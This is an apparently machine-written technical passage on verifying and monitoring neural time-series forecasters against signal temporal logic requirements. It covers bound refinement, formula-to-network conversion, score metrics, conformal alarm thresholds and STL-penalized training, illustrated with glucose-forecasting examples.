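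The formula can help determine which times need the most computation. Wright and Stark check STL requirements on ranges computed from differential equations, and they work out in advance when each part of the formula can affect the result. Their program skips the computationally intensive calculation at other times. In (x < 75) → F[0,2](x > 80), for instance, the recovery matters only at steps where glucose might be below 75.

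*Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2026) starts from the undefined verdicts, labels each with the time steps that caused it, and recomputes only those steps more precisely. In one example, this was seven times as fast as refining without the labels. Both methods concern physical models, but the same idea should suit forecasters. In the straight-line example, with errors of up to 1.5, step 1 is clearly safe even with rough bounds, so any extra computation should go to step 2.

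### Overlapping windows

Some networks read a time series through a sliding window and produce one output for each position. With a window of 12 readings, neighboring positions share 11. Xaver Fink, Borja Fernandez Adiego and Joost-Pieter Katoen study STL requirements on the outputs of such networks in *Verifying STL Properties of Sliding-Window Neural Classifiers under Adversarial Perturbations*, a workshop paper announced in RWTH Aachen's *Paper at RExAI 2026*. Adversarial perturbations are the most harmful errors possible, not random ones.

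Because the windows overlap, the same reading can appear in several of them, and any error in it is the same each time. A verifier should therefore apply the noise to the whole series and then cut it into windows. Disturbing each window separately would allow the same reading to be 4 too low in one window and 4 too high in the next. If 82 + d and 82 − d in the example are outputs from neighboring windows, this is how the false violation arises.

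A verifier can combine the search for violations with refinement of the bounds, in a loop of three steps:

1. Search for a disturbed series that violates the formula. If the search finds one, stop and return it.
2. Bound the network's output for every window and score the formula on those bounds. If the lowest possible score is positive, stop, because the requirement is proved.
3. Otherwise, split the region of possible noise or tighten the bounds, and repeat.

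The search is needed to show that a violation is real, and the bounds are needed to rule one out. The loop may still run for a very long time when the worst-case score is close to zero.

Fink and colleagues study classifiers, which assign a category to each window instead of forecasting values. A formula about one forecast doesn't involve overlapping windows, because the network reads the history only once. Overlap matters when a requirement compares successive forecasts. For example, the requirement "A low-glucose alarm must not switch off and on again within 15 minutes" depends on four forecasts whose histories almost entirely overlap.

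### The formula as part of the network

Scoring the formula after bounding the forecast discards the links between steps. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, avoid this by converting the formula itself into a ReLU network. The conversion is possible because a score consists of margins, minima and maxima, and four ReLU units are enough for the maximum of two numbers:

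max(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)]

The first two terms add up to x + y and the last two to |x − y|. For margins of −2 and 6, the formula gives ½(4 − 0 + 0 + 8) = 6. Reversing the signs of the last two terms gives the minimum.

The first layer of the converted formula computes the margin of each predicate at each step. Later layers combine the margins in pairs, round by round, until one value remains. An "always" over 12 steps needs four rounds and 11 comparisons, or 44 ReLU units, plus some units that copy values forward. The number of layers grows logarithmically with the signal length and linearly with the size of the formula. The formula fixes all the weights, so nothing is trained. The method requires bounded time windows and predicates that are linear in the signal, such as x > 70.

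Attaching this network to a forecaster creates a larger network that takes the readings as input and outputs the score. The original question then becomes whether the score can be zero or less for any input in a given region, which network verifiers are built to answer. *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Feedback Controllers for Temporal Logic Tasks* (Fainekos, 2024) lists CROWN and the star-set program NNV among the existing tools that can do this.

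In the two-step example, the margins of x > 80 are 2 + d and 2 − d. A verifier with linear bounds cancels the d terms and gets a sum of exactly 4, so the score is ½[4 + ReLU(2d) + ReLU(−2d)]. A ReLU is never negative, so the score is at least 2, and the false violation disappears without any splitting. The conversion alone isn't enough, because a verifier that used plain ranges and didn't track d would again get −2 as the lower end, and the upper end would rise from 6 to 14.

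If the forecaster also consists only of ReLU and linear units, an exact verifier can decide the question. Many forecasters have other kinds of units. For these, a program that bounds each unit's output between lines can still analyze the combined network, but the result may be inconclusive.

Hashemi and colleagues offer another method for general networks, based on how fast the score can change with the inputs. As with rescaled predicates, dividing a positive score by that rate gives the radius of a safe zone around the input. In the straight-line example, the rate is 5, so the noise tolerance is 8/5, or 1.6. For a larger region, the program samples points until their safe zones cover the whole region. This can work well for a control system with a few uncertain starting values, but for a forecaster with a long history, the number of sample points grows exponentially with the number of readings,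 as it does with splitting.

### Cost and scale

Hashemi and colleagues developed the conversion for control systems, where a neural network controls a vehicle or machine and a second network may predict how the vehicle or machine responds. The uncertain input is the starting state. Each time step adds another copy of both networks, so requirements that span many time steps lead to very deep networks.

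Tran and colleagues timed the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They compared it with their own method, which computes star sets for the system's states and checks the temporal formula on them directly.

| Time steps | Formula as a network | Formula checked on star sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.5 s | 1.8 s |
| 20 | 76.0 s | 5.9 s |
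| 30 | 137.2 s | 9.1 s |
| 50 | 356.7 s | 29.0 s |

The direct method was between 8 and 15 times as fast, though the comparison covers only one requirement on one small controller. Converting the formula gave a range of scores, from 26.9 to 48.2 for up to 30 steps and from 24.1 to 44.3 for 50, so the requirement holds with a wide margin. The direct method gave only a probability, 95.12% in every case. This is presumably below 100% only because the assumed normal distribution extends beyond the set of starting states that the program checked. Four variables, each cut off at 2.5 standard deviations, would give the same figure.

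These times don't apply directly to forecasting. A network that outputs all 12 glucose values at once runs once, so a longer requirement adds a few small layers but no further copies of the network. The time depends more on the size of the network and the length of its input history. An LSTM is hard to check because it applies the same unit to each of its 180 readings in turn, and the bounds can loosen with each one.

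Tran and colleagues verified LSTM and GRU networks that classify images of handwritten digits, with noise at only two time steps. Their most precise star-set method proved the most cases. A program that uses linear bounds proved as many when the noise was small, but fewer as it increased. Tran and colleagues leave temporal requirements on recurrent networks to future work. Existing tools can compute bounds for a small feedforward network, but proving a requirement for a full-size LSTM forecaster under realistic noise remains a research problem. A live glucose monitor would also have to finish the computation within five minutes, before the next reading arrives.

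### When the worst case is too strict

Worst-case verification gives the same weight to an error pattern that occurs once in a million nights as to one that occurs every night. If the noise distribution is known, a verifier can instead calculate the probability that the requirement holds.

*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) places a normal distribution on the coefficients of a star set. Its program works out which coefficients satisfy the formula and computes their total probability. In the two-step example, step 1 is above 80 if d is greater than −2, and step 2 is above 80 if d is less than 2. The program adds the probabilities of the two cases and subtracts the overlap. Since every d belongs to at least one case, it correctly finds that the requirement always holds.

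Some of the published probabilities appear inconsistent. Tran's example concerns a car that, at some point within T steps, gets too close to the one ahead and stays too close for the next five steps. The reported probability of this is about 1.9% for T = 20 but 1.2% for T = 30. Any drive that meets the condition within 20 steps also meets it within 30, so the two figures can't both be right for the same starting states. For the earlier aircraft query, the exact method gives a violation probability of about 9 in a million. At that rate, ten million random samples should contain about 90 violations, but the ten million that Tran and colleagues used for comparison contained four.

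Besset and colleagues use a simpler method. They choose a set of disturbances with a known probability, such as 85%, and prove that the requirement holds for all of them. The requirement then holds with at least that probability, even if it fails for every disturbance outside the set. They tested this on a car driven by a neural network, with random errors in its steering and throttle. They estimated from random simulations that the probability of meeting the requirement was about 98%, while the guaranteed lower bound was 85.3%. Part of the gap comes from using a single set centered on the average disturbance. Adding other sets for which the requirement also holds would raise the lower bound but require more verification.

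## Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores in monitoring

A monitor that checks many forecasts can count the verdicts or combine the scores, and the two summaries can disagree. Suppose models A and B each make ten forecasts, which a monitor scores in mg/dL for "always above 70":

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | +5 nine times, −30 once | +5 seven times, −1 three times |
| Satisfaction rate | 90% | 70% |
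| Mean score | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Worst score | −30 | −1 |
| Mean shortfall | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The satisfaction rate is the share of forecasts that meet the requirement. The mean shortfall is the average distance below the limit, counting forecasts that meet the requirement as zero. Model A has the higher satisfaction rate, but model B does better on the other three measures. Model A has one violation, a predicted glucose of 40 mg/dL, while model B has three, all predictions of 69 mg/dL. The satisfaction rate counts all four violations equally, regardless of their size.

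### What rates and averages hide

The mean loses information too, because it mixes how often forecasts fail with how badly they fail. Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues separate these in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013). If P is the satisfaction rate and no score is zero, then

mean score = P × (mean of the positive scores) + (1 − P) × (mean of the negative scores)

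Model A's mean score is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−30) = 1.5. The mean can be high even when the satisfaction rate is low. If two forecasts score +50 and eight score −5, the mean is 6, but 80% of the forecasts violate the requirement.

Bartocci and colleagues compute robustness scores for a simulated chemical system with two stable states. The requirement is that the number of molecules of one substance reaches 300 within 10 time units and then stays at or above 300 for 15. About 45.5% of runs meet it. The satisfying runs score 169.89 on average and the violating runs −239.52, so most runs end up far from the limit, on one side or the other. The pass rate alone doesn't show this, because a system that hovers around 300 could have the same rate. The overall mean score doesn't show it either, since −53.15 falls between the two groups and is typical of neither. Similarly, when a forecaster generates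 many possible futures, a mean score near zero can indicate that they are all close to the limit or that some meet the requirement by a wide margin while others miss it by a wide margin.

The mean also rises when predictions that are already safe gain margin they don't need. If model A's nine good scores rose from 5 to 9, its mean would be 5.1, higher than B's, even though A still predicts a fall to 40. The mean shortfall would stay at 3.0.

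*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proves that, for certain "eventually" requirements, the control policy with the highest mean score also has the highest probability of satisfaction. The proof needs three assumptions, one of which is that each state of the simplified model either always satisfies the inner formula or never does. Without such assumptions, ranking by satisfaction rate and ranking by mean score can give different results, as they do for A and B.

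The right measure depends on the decision:

- The satisfaction rate suits decisions where every violation costs about the same, such as estimating how many alarms a nurse will have to answer.
- The worst score suits a hard safety limit. It tends to fall as the number of forecasts grows, so it is only fair to compare models on equal numbers of forecasts.
- The mean shortfall suits harm that grows with the depth of the violation.
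- The mean score makes sense only if additional margin is valuable even when the requirement is already met.

The average of the lowest 5% of scores, for example, is a compromise between the mean and the worst score. Renganathan (2026) likewise says in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* that the lower tail of the score's distribution describes the risk of severe violation.

None of these measures shows which model predicts better, since model A's −30 may have been a correct warning.

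### Verdicts close to the limit

If every predicted reading were 2 mg/dL higher, model B's satisfaction rate would rise from 70% to 100%, while A's would stay at 90%. Renganathan relates this sensitivity to the share of scores close to zero. If no score changes by more than d, verdicts can change only for forecasts that score between −d and d, so the satisfaction rate can change by at most the share of forecasts in that range. For d = 2, that share is 30% for B and zero for A.

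Ma and colleagues measured a similar effect on recorded data. They took ten-hour segments of air quality and traffic readings, each from one location, and counted how many satisfied a requirement with a limit of 50 and how many satisfied it with a limit of 51.

| Requirement | Limit 50 | Limit 51 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality index always below the limit | 2,807 | 2,895 | 88 |
| Air quality index eventually below the limit | 6,670 | 6,731 | 61 |
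| Traffic always below the limit | 1,241 | 1,359 | 118 |
| Traffic eventually below the limit | 4,220 | 4,283 | 63 |

Ma and colleagues consider these differences too large to ignore. The 88 extra segments raise the air quality count by 3.1%, and the 118 extra segments raise the traffic count by 9.5%. The changes are smaller as a share of all verdicts. The test covered at least 7,493 air quality segments, because that many satisfy "eventually below 80", so at most 1.2% of their verdicts changed.

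A list of scores would have shown this sensitivity without a second run. The 88 segments all peak at 50 or just above, so with a limit of 50 they score between −1 and 0. Raising the limit by 1 raises every score for this formula by 1, so the same list gives the count for any limit, whereas a list of verdicts gives it for only one. This works for formulas with a single threshold, but a formula with several thresholds needs a new calculation.

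Prediction errors are also most likely to change the verdict near the limit. Bortolussi and colleagues trained a program on the scores of known formulas to predict the score of a new formula on the same signal, and used the sign of the predicted score as the verdict. More than 96% of the verdicts were correct, and the wrong ones were mostly for formulas whose true score was close to zero. A predicted score can have the wrong sign only if its error is at least as large as the true score's magnitude. For signals with three values per step, the median error was 0.039 and about 1% of errors exceeded 0.689, so the program could easily get the sign wrong for a true score of 0.02 but would almost never do so for a score of 0.7. The same argument about signs applies to a forecaster, although this program predicts scores of formulas rather than future values.

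A verdict can be correct even when the margin is small. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a robot's camera images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the predicate "object not grasped" holds if that list is within a distance of 0.409 from a reference. In one example, the margins over four steps are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019, so the requirement that the predicate always hold fails by 0.019. A limit of 0.43 would have reversed the verdict, but the violation is real because the robot has grasped the object in the last image.

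If a monitor's typical error is known, the monitor can label such cases too close to call. These cases need further checking, for example with a new sensor reading. Ignoring this one would have meant missing the grasp.

### Binary values and overlap percentages

Researchers who verify networks under noisy inputs also have to choose between verdicts and grades. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Neelanjana Pal, Diego Manzanas Lopez and Taylor Johnson compare two ranges at each time step. The reachable range contains every output that the noise could cause. The allowed range lies around the true value. They use three measures:

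- The robustness value is 1 if the reachable range lies entirely inside the allowed range, and 0 otherwise.
- Percentage sample robustness (PR) is the share of time steps with a value of 1.
- Percentage overlap robustness (POR) finds what share of the reachable range lies inside the allowed range at each step, then averages these shares.

Suppose the allowed range is 0.45 to 0.55 and the reachable range is 0.44 to 0.52. The robustness value is 0 because the reachable range starts too low. The overlap is 0.07 of the reachable range's width of 0.08, or 87.5%. Neither value is an STL score, but the same ranges also give one. For the requirement that the output stay within the allowed range, the STL score is the worst-case margin, which is the smaller of 0.44 − 0.45 = −0.01 and 0.55 − 0.52 = 0.03, or −0.01.

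PR is therefore a satisfaction rate over time steps, computed for the worst case. If it is 100%, the output stays within the allowed range at every time step, whatever the noise. A lower PR doesn't prove that a violation is possible, because the method can overestimate the reachable range.

Other reachable ranges show how the measures differ:

| Reachable range | Robustness value | Overlap | Worst-case margin |
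|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 1 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 0.451 to 0.549 | 1 | 100% | 0.001 |
| 0.44 to 0.52 | 0 | 87.5% | −0.01 |
| 0.44 to 0.55 | 0 | 90.9% | −0.01 |
| 0.56 to 0.60 | 0 | 0% | −0.05 |
| 0.90 to 0.94 | 0 | 0% | −0.39 |

The overlap is 0% whenever the ranges are separate, so it can't distinguish an output that is slightly too high from one that is far too high. It is also 100% whenever the reachable range fits inside the allowed range, however little room is left.

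A reachable range contains no probabilities, so an overlap of 87.5% does not mean an 87.5% chance of an acceptable output. Typical noise might produce outputs between 0.44 and 0.45 most of the time, or no input might produce them. A less certain network can also have a higher overlap. Extending the upper end of the reachable range from 0.52 to 0.55 raises the overlap from 87.5% to 90.9%, because all of the added part is inside the allowed range.

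Pal and colleagues tested a network that estimates a battery's charge, as a percentage of its capacity, from five inputs that include voltage, current and temperature. They allowed ±5% around the true charge and checked 100 consecutive time steps. With noise on only one input, PR and POR stayed at 100% for noise of up to 10% of the mean. With noise on all five inputs, the results were very different:

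| Noise on all inputs | PR | POR | Estimated worst-case margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| 2.5% | 0% | 73.87% | −1.8 |
| 5% | 0% | 35.95% | −8.9 |
| 10% | 0% | 17.89% | −23 |

The last column is a rough estimate from the overlaps, assuming that the limits are 5 percentage points either side of the true charge and that each reachable range is centered on it. At 2.5% noise, a range that covers the whole allowed band of 10 points with an overlap of 73.87% must be about 13.5 points wide, so it extends 1.8 points beyond each limit. The calculated widths roughly double when the noise doubles, and the estimate for 1% noise assumes the same proportion.

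PR falls from 100% to 0% between the first two rows and cannot fall further. At 2.5% noise, the outputs may exceed the limits by less than 2 points, so a PR of 0% does not mean that the network fails completely. POR and the margin both distinguish the three noisier cases, but the margin also shows how much wider the limits would have to be to contain the outputs.

The battery results were identical whether the noise affected only the latest of 30 time steps or all 30, although at 2.5% noise the check took 0.8 seconds for the latest step and 59 seconds for all 30. Pal and colleagues suggest that noise in the latest step has the most influence. A simpler explanation may be that the network processes each time step separately, as a diagram in Pal's *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) suggests. In that case, noise in earlier steps can't affect the latest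 output.

### When limits follow the true value

The second network in the study predicts how many more cycles a turbofan engine can run before it fails. With noise on one input at the latest step, PR was 13% at every noise level tested. (The paper's text gives these levels as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, but its results table lists 1%, 2.5% and 5%.) If noise caused the failed robustness checks, PR should fall as the noise grows.

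The main cause is the network's ordinary forecast error. The allowed range is ±10 cycles around the true remaining life, but Pal gives the network's RMSE as 17.02 cycles, so many forecasts miss the range before any noise is added. If errors of that size were normally distributed around zero, about 44% of forecasts would fall within the range, so the one engine in the test was probably harder to predict than most.

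Suppose an engine has 100 cycles left, the network predicts 117, and noise can move the prediction between 116 and 118. Limits of 90 to 110 around the true value give a worst-case margin of −8, while limits of 107 to 127 around the network's undisturbed prediction give a worst-case margin of 9. The network is inaccurate but barely sensitive to noise, and both margins are needed to show this. Pal and colleagues formally define robustness by comparing disturbed outputs with the undisturbed output, but in their experiments they compare disturbed outputs with the true value.

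When noise affected all 30 time steps of the turbofan input, PR fell from 13% to 12% and then 8%, while POR fell only from 13.31% to 12.64%. Both drops are small compared with the 87% of steps that already fail at the lowest noise level.

Pal also uses an "un-robustness grade", which is closer to an STL score because it measures the largest deviation. In the example, a network reconstructs a signal of 100 values after a sudden spike. At 95 of the 100 steps, the output stays within 0.0233 of the original signal, so PR is 95%. At the worst step, the lower end of the reachable range is 0.6695 and the limit is 0.7057, so the worst-case margin is −0.0362. Pal divides the size of this margin by the tolerance of 0.0233 and gets a grade of about 1.55. The written definition instead measures the deviation from the original signal, which would give about 2.55. A grade above 1 means a violation under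 the written definition, while any grade above 0 does under the worked calculation. Either version complements PR by measuring how far the output leaves the limits, since PR measures only how often it does.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

A forecaster that always predicts 120 mg/dL has a satisfaction rate of 100% for "always above 70", and its mean and worst scores are both 50. To detect when such a forecaster is wrong, the monitor also has to score the real readings once they arrive. A missed violation occurs when the forecast meets the requirement but the real readings don't, and a false alarm is the opposite. The score error is again the predicted score minus the observed one.

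Here are invented scores for eight time windows and the requirement G[1,3](x > 70), which covers three predicted readings:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 30 | 22 | 15 | 8 | 3 | −2 | −6 | −18 |
| Forecaster C | 27 | 24 | 11 | 10 | −1 | 1 | −4 | −10 |
| Forecaster D | 45 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 12 | −10 | −15 | −35 |
| Always 120 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

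The comparison gives:

| | Missed violations, out of 3 | False alarms, out of 5 | Mean absolute score error | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster C | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Forecaster D | 0 | 0 | 12.9 | 18 |
| Always 120 | 3 | 0 | 43.5 | 68 |

The constant forecast misses every violation. Choosing between C and D is harder. D gets every verdict right but exaggerates the margins in both directions. C estimates the margins much better, and its two wrong verdicts are for windows that come within 3 mg/dL of the limit. Eight windows are too few to tell whether D's perfect record would last. On this evidence, D is better for an alarm that only has to sound or stay silent. C is probably better for a controller that adjusts a dose to the size of the predicted dip, since D's exaggerated margins would make the controller overreact to every low.

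The mean score error can mislead if most windows are far from the limit. Predicting a score of 80 instead of 60 adds as much to the mean as predicting 10 instead of −10, but only the second error misses a violation. Calculating the error separately for windows with observed scores near or below zero helps reveal such cases. A small score error also doesn't prove that the forecast had the right shape. If the forecast and the real readings both have a lowest value of 66, the score error is zero even if the dips occur at different steps.

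The dropout comparison by Ma and colleagues shows that ordinary accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of verdicts. For air quality, two settings with accuracies of 0.78 and 0.80 had F1 scores of 0.12 and 0.81, respectively. For traffic, the setting with an accuracy of 0.79 had an F1 score of 0.17, while another with an accuracy of 0.51 had an F1 score of 0.67. The paper describes this accuracy both as the share of real sequences inside the predicted ranges and as a scaled squared error, but the mismatch with F1 is present under either description.

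An F1 score combines missed violations and false alarms, so it is better to report the two separately, along with the number of windows that contained a real violation. When the signal is near the limit, the verdict from the measured signal may also be wrong because the sensor is noisy.

Acting on an alarm changes the outcome. If a patient eats after a low-glucose warning and stays above 70, the correct warning will look like a false alarm in the records. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by defining the true future as what would happen without a warning. In practice, that requires a simulator or recordings from a period when the monitor ran without issuing warnings.

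### Setting an alert level

An alarm sounds when the predicted score is at or below the alert level. This level often needs to be above zero because forecasts have errors.

Luo and colleagues set the alert level to limit the share of dangerous situations that occur without a warning. They apply conformal prediction only to past cases that were actually dangerous. Suppose 39 recorded windows ended in a violation, and the forecaster's two highest predicted scores for them were 21 and 12. With an alert level of 12, the alarm would have missed only the window that scored 21. By the usual ranking argument, a new dangerous window has at most a 2 in 40 chance, or 5%, of scoring above 12. If 11 of the 39 dangerous windows had positive predicted scores, an alert level of zero would have missed 28% of them.

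For a 5% miss rate, the method needs at least 19 dangerous windows. Its 95% rate applies only to dangerous windows, so the method can't meet that rate while failing on every rare violation, as the calibrated lower bounds on the score can.

The method works with any forecaster, even a useless one. For the forecaster that always predicts 120, every dangerous window has a predicted score of 50, so the alert level becomes 50 and the alarm is always on. Luo and colleagues point out that a system that always warns is trivially safe by their definition. A bad forecaster causes false alarms rather than missed violations, and users need to know the rates of both. In their driver-warning and robot-grasping tests, many setups had a false alarm rate below 1%.

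Several systems that predict robot failures calibrate on safe cases instead, to limit false alarms. They monitor vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, and give each step a failure score that rises with the risk. One method in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) takes the highest failure score from each successful run and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs exceeds it.

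The same idea works for a glucose alarm that repeats its check all night. A designer can record the lowest predicted score from each of 99 nights without a violation. If the alarm sounds only when a score falls below the fifth-lowest of these values, a new night without a violation has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Calibrating on single checks would be much less strict, since a 5% false alarm rate per check means almost five false alarms a night on average.

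One fixed threshold may not suit every part of a task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes over time. At each step, it is the average failure score of successful runs plus a margin calculated from other successful runs. This lets a robot have a higher score during a difficult movement without setting off the alarm. The limit on false alarms holds for whole runs, though only approximately on tasks the robot has not seen. For glucose, the threshold might similarly depend on how recently the patient ate, as long as each part of the day has enough calibration data.

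Limits on missed violations and false alarms can conflict. For example, catching 95% of violations might require an alert level of 12, while the limit on false alarms requires a level of −3, so no single level satisfies both. The developer has to relax one of the limits, shorten the forecast or improve the forecaster. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* describes a procedure that tests each candidate threshold against two risk targets and issues no threshold if none passes. That is a sensible default for a safety monitor, because an alarm with an unsuitable level may give users false confidence.

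Like other conformal guarantees, the calibrated miss rate is an average, so a particular alarm may miss more than 5% of dangerous cases. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which chooses a threshold that meets the target with high probability but needs more data. If the alert level is the highest predicted score among the dangerous cases, 59 independent cases are enough for 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. With 19 cases, the average miss rate meets the target, but the confidence that a particular alarm meets it is only 62%.

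Misses can also occur together. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who rarely faces more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found no strong correlation between failures in two real driving datasets. A manufacturer of glucose monitors is in the same position as the fleet company, since one faulty batch of sensors could cause missed warnings for many patients on the same night.

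Some monitors need several alert levels, such as a notification and a loud alarm. Each level needs its own calibration, on cases as severe as those it should catch. A loud alarm for glucose below 50 should be calibrated on past windows with observed scores below −20, which are likely to be scarce. The cutoffs in Dong and colleagues' insulin rule need the same kind of calibration, since they switch the dose at fixed scores even if the forecaster tends to predict too high.

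A brief dip and a long fall can have the same score, so the alert should also show which time step and which part of the formula determined the score. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* describes the lack of information about causes as a major limitation of monitors that predict only the score.

An alert level is valid only for the network and formula it was calibrated for. If a new version of the network predicts 10 mg/dL higher than the old one, an alarm that used to sound at a predicted score of 12 now has to sound at 22 to catch the same cases. Retraining can also change the errors in less obvious ways, so the developer has to recalibrate the alert level for each new version.

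## Training or correcting a forecaster with the score

A developer can use the score to change a network's forecasts as well as measure them, either by penalizing violations during training or by moving each finished forecast to the nearest sequence that meets the requirement. Both methods raise the satisfaction rate, but whether they improve the forecaster depends on what the requirement describes.

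### Why the exact score gives a weak training signal

A network learns by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of error, and then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. If the loss includes the robustness score, the program also needs the score's gradient with respect to each predicted value.

For G[0,3](x > 70) at step 0 of the example forecast, the margins are 26, 18, 9 and 3. The score depends only on the smallest margin, so the whole gradient goes to the time step where the forecast is 73. Kogkalidis (2026) calls this "selection" in *Backward through Time, Algebraically*. Selection is probably less harmful in a forecaster than in path planning, because a network's outputs share weights, so an update for one step usually changes the predictions for neighboring steps too.

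### A smooth minimum

The usual remedy replaces the minimum of n margins with a log-sum-exp:

−T × ln(e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

The temperature T has the same unit as the margins. A low temperature keeps the result close to the true minimum, and a high one spreads the gradient over more steps. For the four margins above:

| | Result | Error | Share of the gradient on 96, 88, 79 and 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
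| Exact minimum | 3 | 0 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% |
| T = 1 | 2.998 | 0.002 | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.2%, 99.8% |
| T = 10 | −3.27 | 6.27 | 5.4%, 11.9%, 29.3%, 53.4% |

At T = 1, the smoothing has almost no effect, so nearly all of the gradient still goes to one reading. At T = 10, every reading gets a share of the gradient, but the score is negative even though the forecast meets the requirement. Training with a loss that penalizes negative scores would then push the forecast up unnecessarily.

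The smooth minimum is never above the true minimum and at most T × ln n below it. The error is largest when all margins are equal. An "always" formula can therefore look violated when it is satisfied, but it can't look satisfied when it is violated. The error grows with the window. For a steady forecast of 73 mg/dL and T = 1, the smooth minimum falls below zero once the window has 21 readings. To keep the error within 1 mg/dL over 12 readings, T must be at most 0.4.

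For "eventually", the smooth maximum errs upward, which is worse because a violated formula can get a positive score. Four readings of 79 violate F[0,3](x > 80) by 1, but at T = 1 the smooth score is 0.39. Formulas that contain both operators can err in either direction. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) gives a path-planning example in which a simulated vehicle enters a forbidden region by 0.015 m, but the smooth score is +0.024.

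Subtracting T × ln n from the smooth maximum removes the false positives, but Damera and colleagues show that the gradient on the violating steps can still shrink as a plan gets longer. For a simulated robot arm, those steps' share of the gradient fell from 22% to 4% when the plan grew from 10 to 80 seconds. The share stayed at 100% with the researchers' own approximation, which gives exactly zero gradient to values far from the minimum. With its smoothing parameter set to 10, this approximation gives 2.6 for the four margins above and puts 80% of the gradient on the 73 and 20% on the 79. The dilution matters less for a 12-step forecast than for a plan with thousands of steps.

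Kogkalidis prefers to average inside the logarithm instead of summing, so that a steady signal gets the same score whatever the window length. However, averaging overestimates the score for "always". For the eight-reading forecast with a single dip to 68, the exact score of G[0,7](x > 70) is −2, but the averaged version gives 0.07 at T = 1 and 7.7 at T = 10. The result of training should therefore be checked with the exact score, whichever smooth score was used.

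### Penalizing violations

Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, add the penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × max(0, −score)

The penalty is zero once a forecast satisfies the formula, so additional margin does not reduce the loss. The weight λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and compliance.

In one of their small examples, an LSTM reads ten steps of an artificial signal and predicts the next ten. The researchers know that the signal later settles between 0.4 and 0.6, but the training data end before then. They run the network past the end of the data and apply the penalty there, and its long forecasts settle in the right range. Because the formula supplies knowledge that is missing from the data, no data would correct the network if that knowledge were wrong.

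Leung and colleagues stress that the penalty doesn't guarantee compliance. Steering a trained model with the score's gradient doesn't guarantee it either. When Kapoor and colleagues did this with a diffusion model that generates robot paths, only 52% of the paths satisfied one of the two formulas they tried, and 63% satisfied the other.

### STLnet

*STLnet* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2020) takes the network's prediction, finds the nearest sequence that satisfies the formula, and trains the network to predict something closer to that sequence. It does not use the score's gradient.

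Before training, a program rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives, each of which sets a range for the value at certain steps. A sequence satisfies the formula if it fits at least one alternative. "Always" puts a limit on every step of one alternative, while "eventually" creates a separate alternative for each step at which the condition could come true. In the paper's example, x must be at least 1 at steps 0 to 3, and at most 5 at one or more of steps 1 to 3. This gives three alternatives. Suppose the network predicts 0, 6.1, 7.2 and 0.5:

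| Step that must be at most 5 | Nearest sequence | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5, 7.2, 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1, 6.1, 5, 1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1, 6.1, 7.2, 1 | 1.5 |

The program chooses the last one. The loss then combines two distances, with a weight β between 0 and 1:

loss = β × (distance to the real sequence) + (1 − β) × (distance to the corrected sequence)

After training, the developer can use the network alone or correct each forecast in the same way. Correction guarantees that every forecast satisfies the formula, provided the formula can be satisfied.

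The list of alternatives can grow exponentially. For example, G[0,5] F[0,4](x > 0) has five choices for each of six steps, or 15,625 combinations before the program removes duplicates and redundant ones. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026), a later method, builds such corrections into the network. One version has the same exponential growth, and another avoids it with a looser approximation.

Ma and colleagues tested STLnet on six artificial datasets of 50,000 sequences each, with an LSTM and a transformer. The baselines were the same networks without STLnet. Some of the results, averaged over 25 runs:

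| Network and property | Satisfied, baseline | Satisfied, STLnet | RMSE, baseline | RMSE, STLnet | RMSE, STLnet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a spike occurs at some point | 0.84% | 75.64% | 2.188 | 1.151 | 1.162 |
| LSTM, a rare event affects a second variable | 59.54% | 61.85% | 8.603 | 8.532 | 7.122 |
| Transformer, values stay between −1 and 1 | 0.36% | 51.00% | 0.124 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
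| Transformer, limited change per step | 49.44% | 76.08% | 105.2 | 111.7 | 111.7 |
| Transformer, a rare event affects a second variable | 20.08% | 20.32% | 8.156 | 8.326 | 2.657 |

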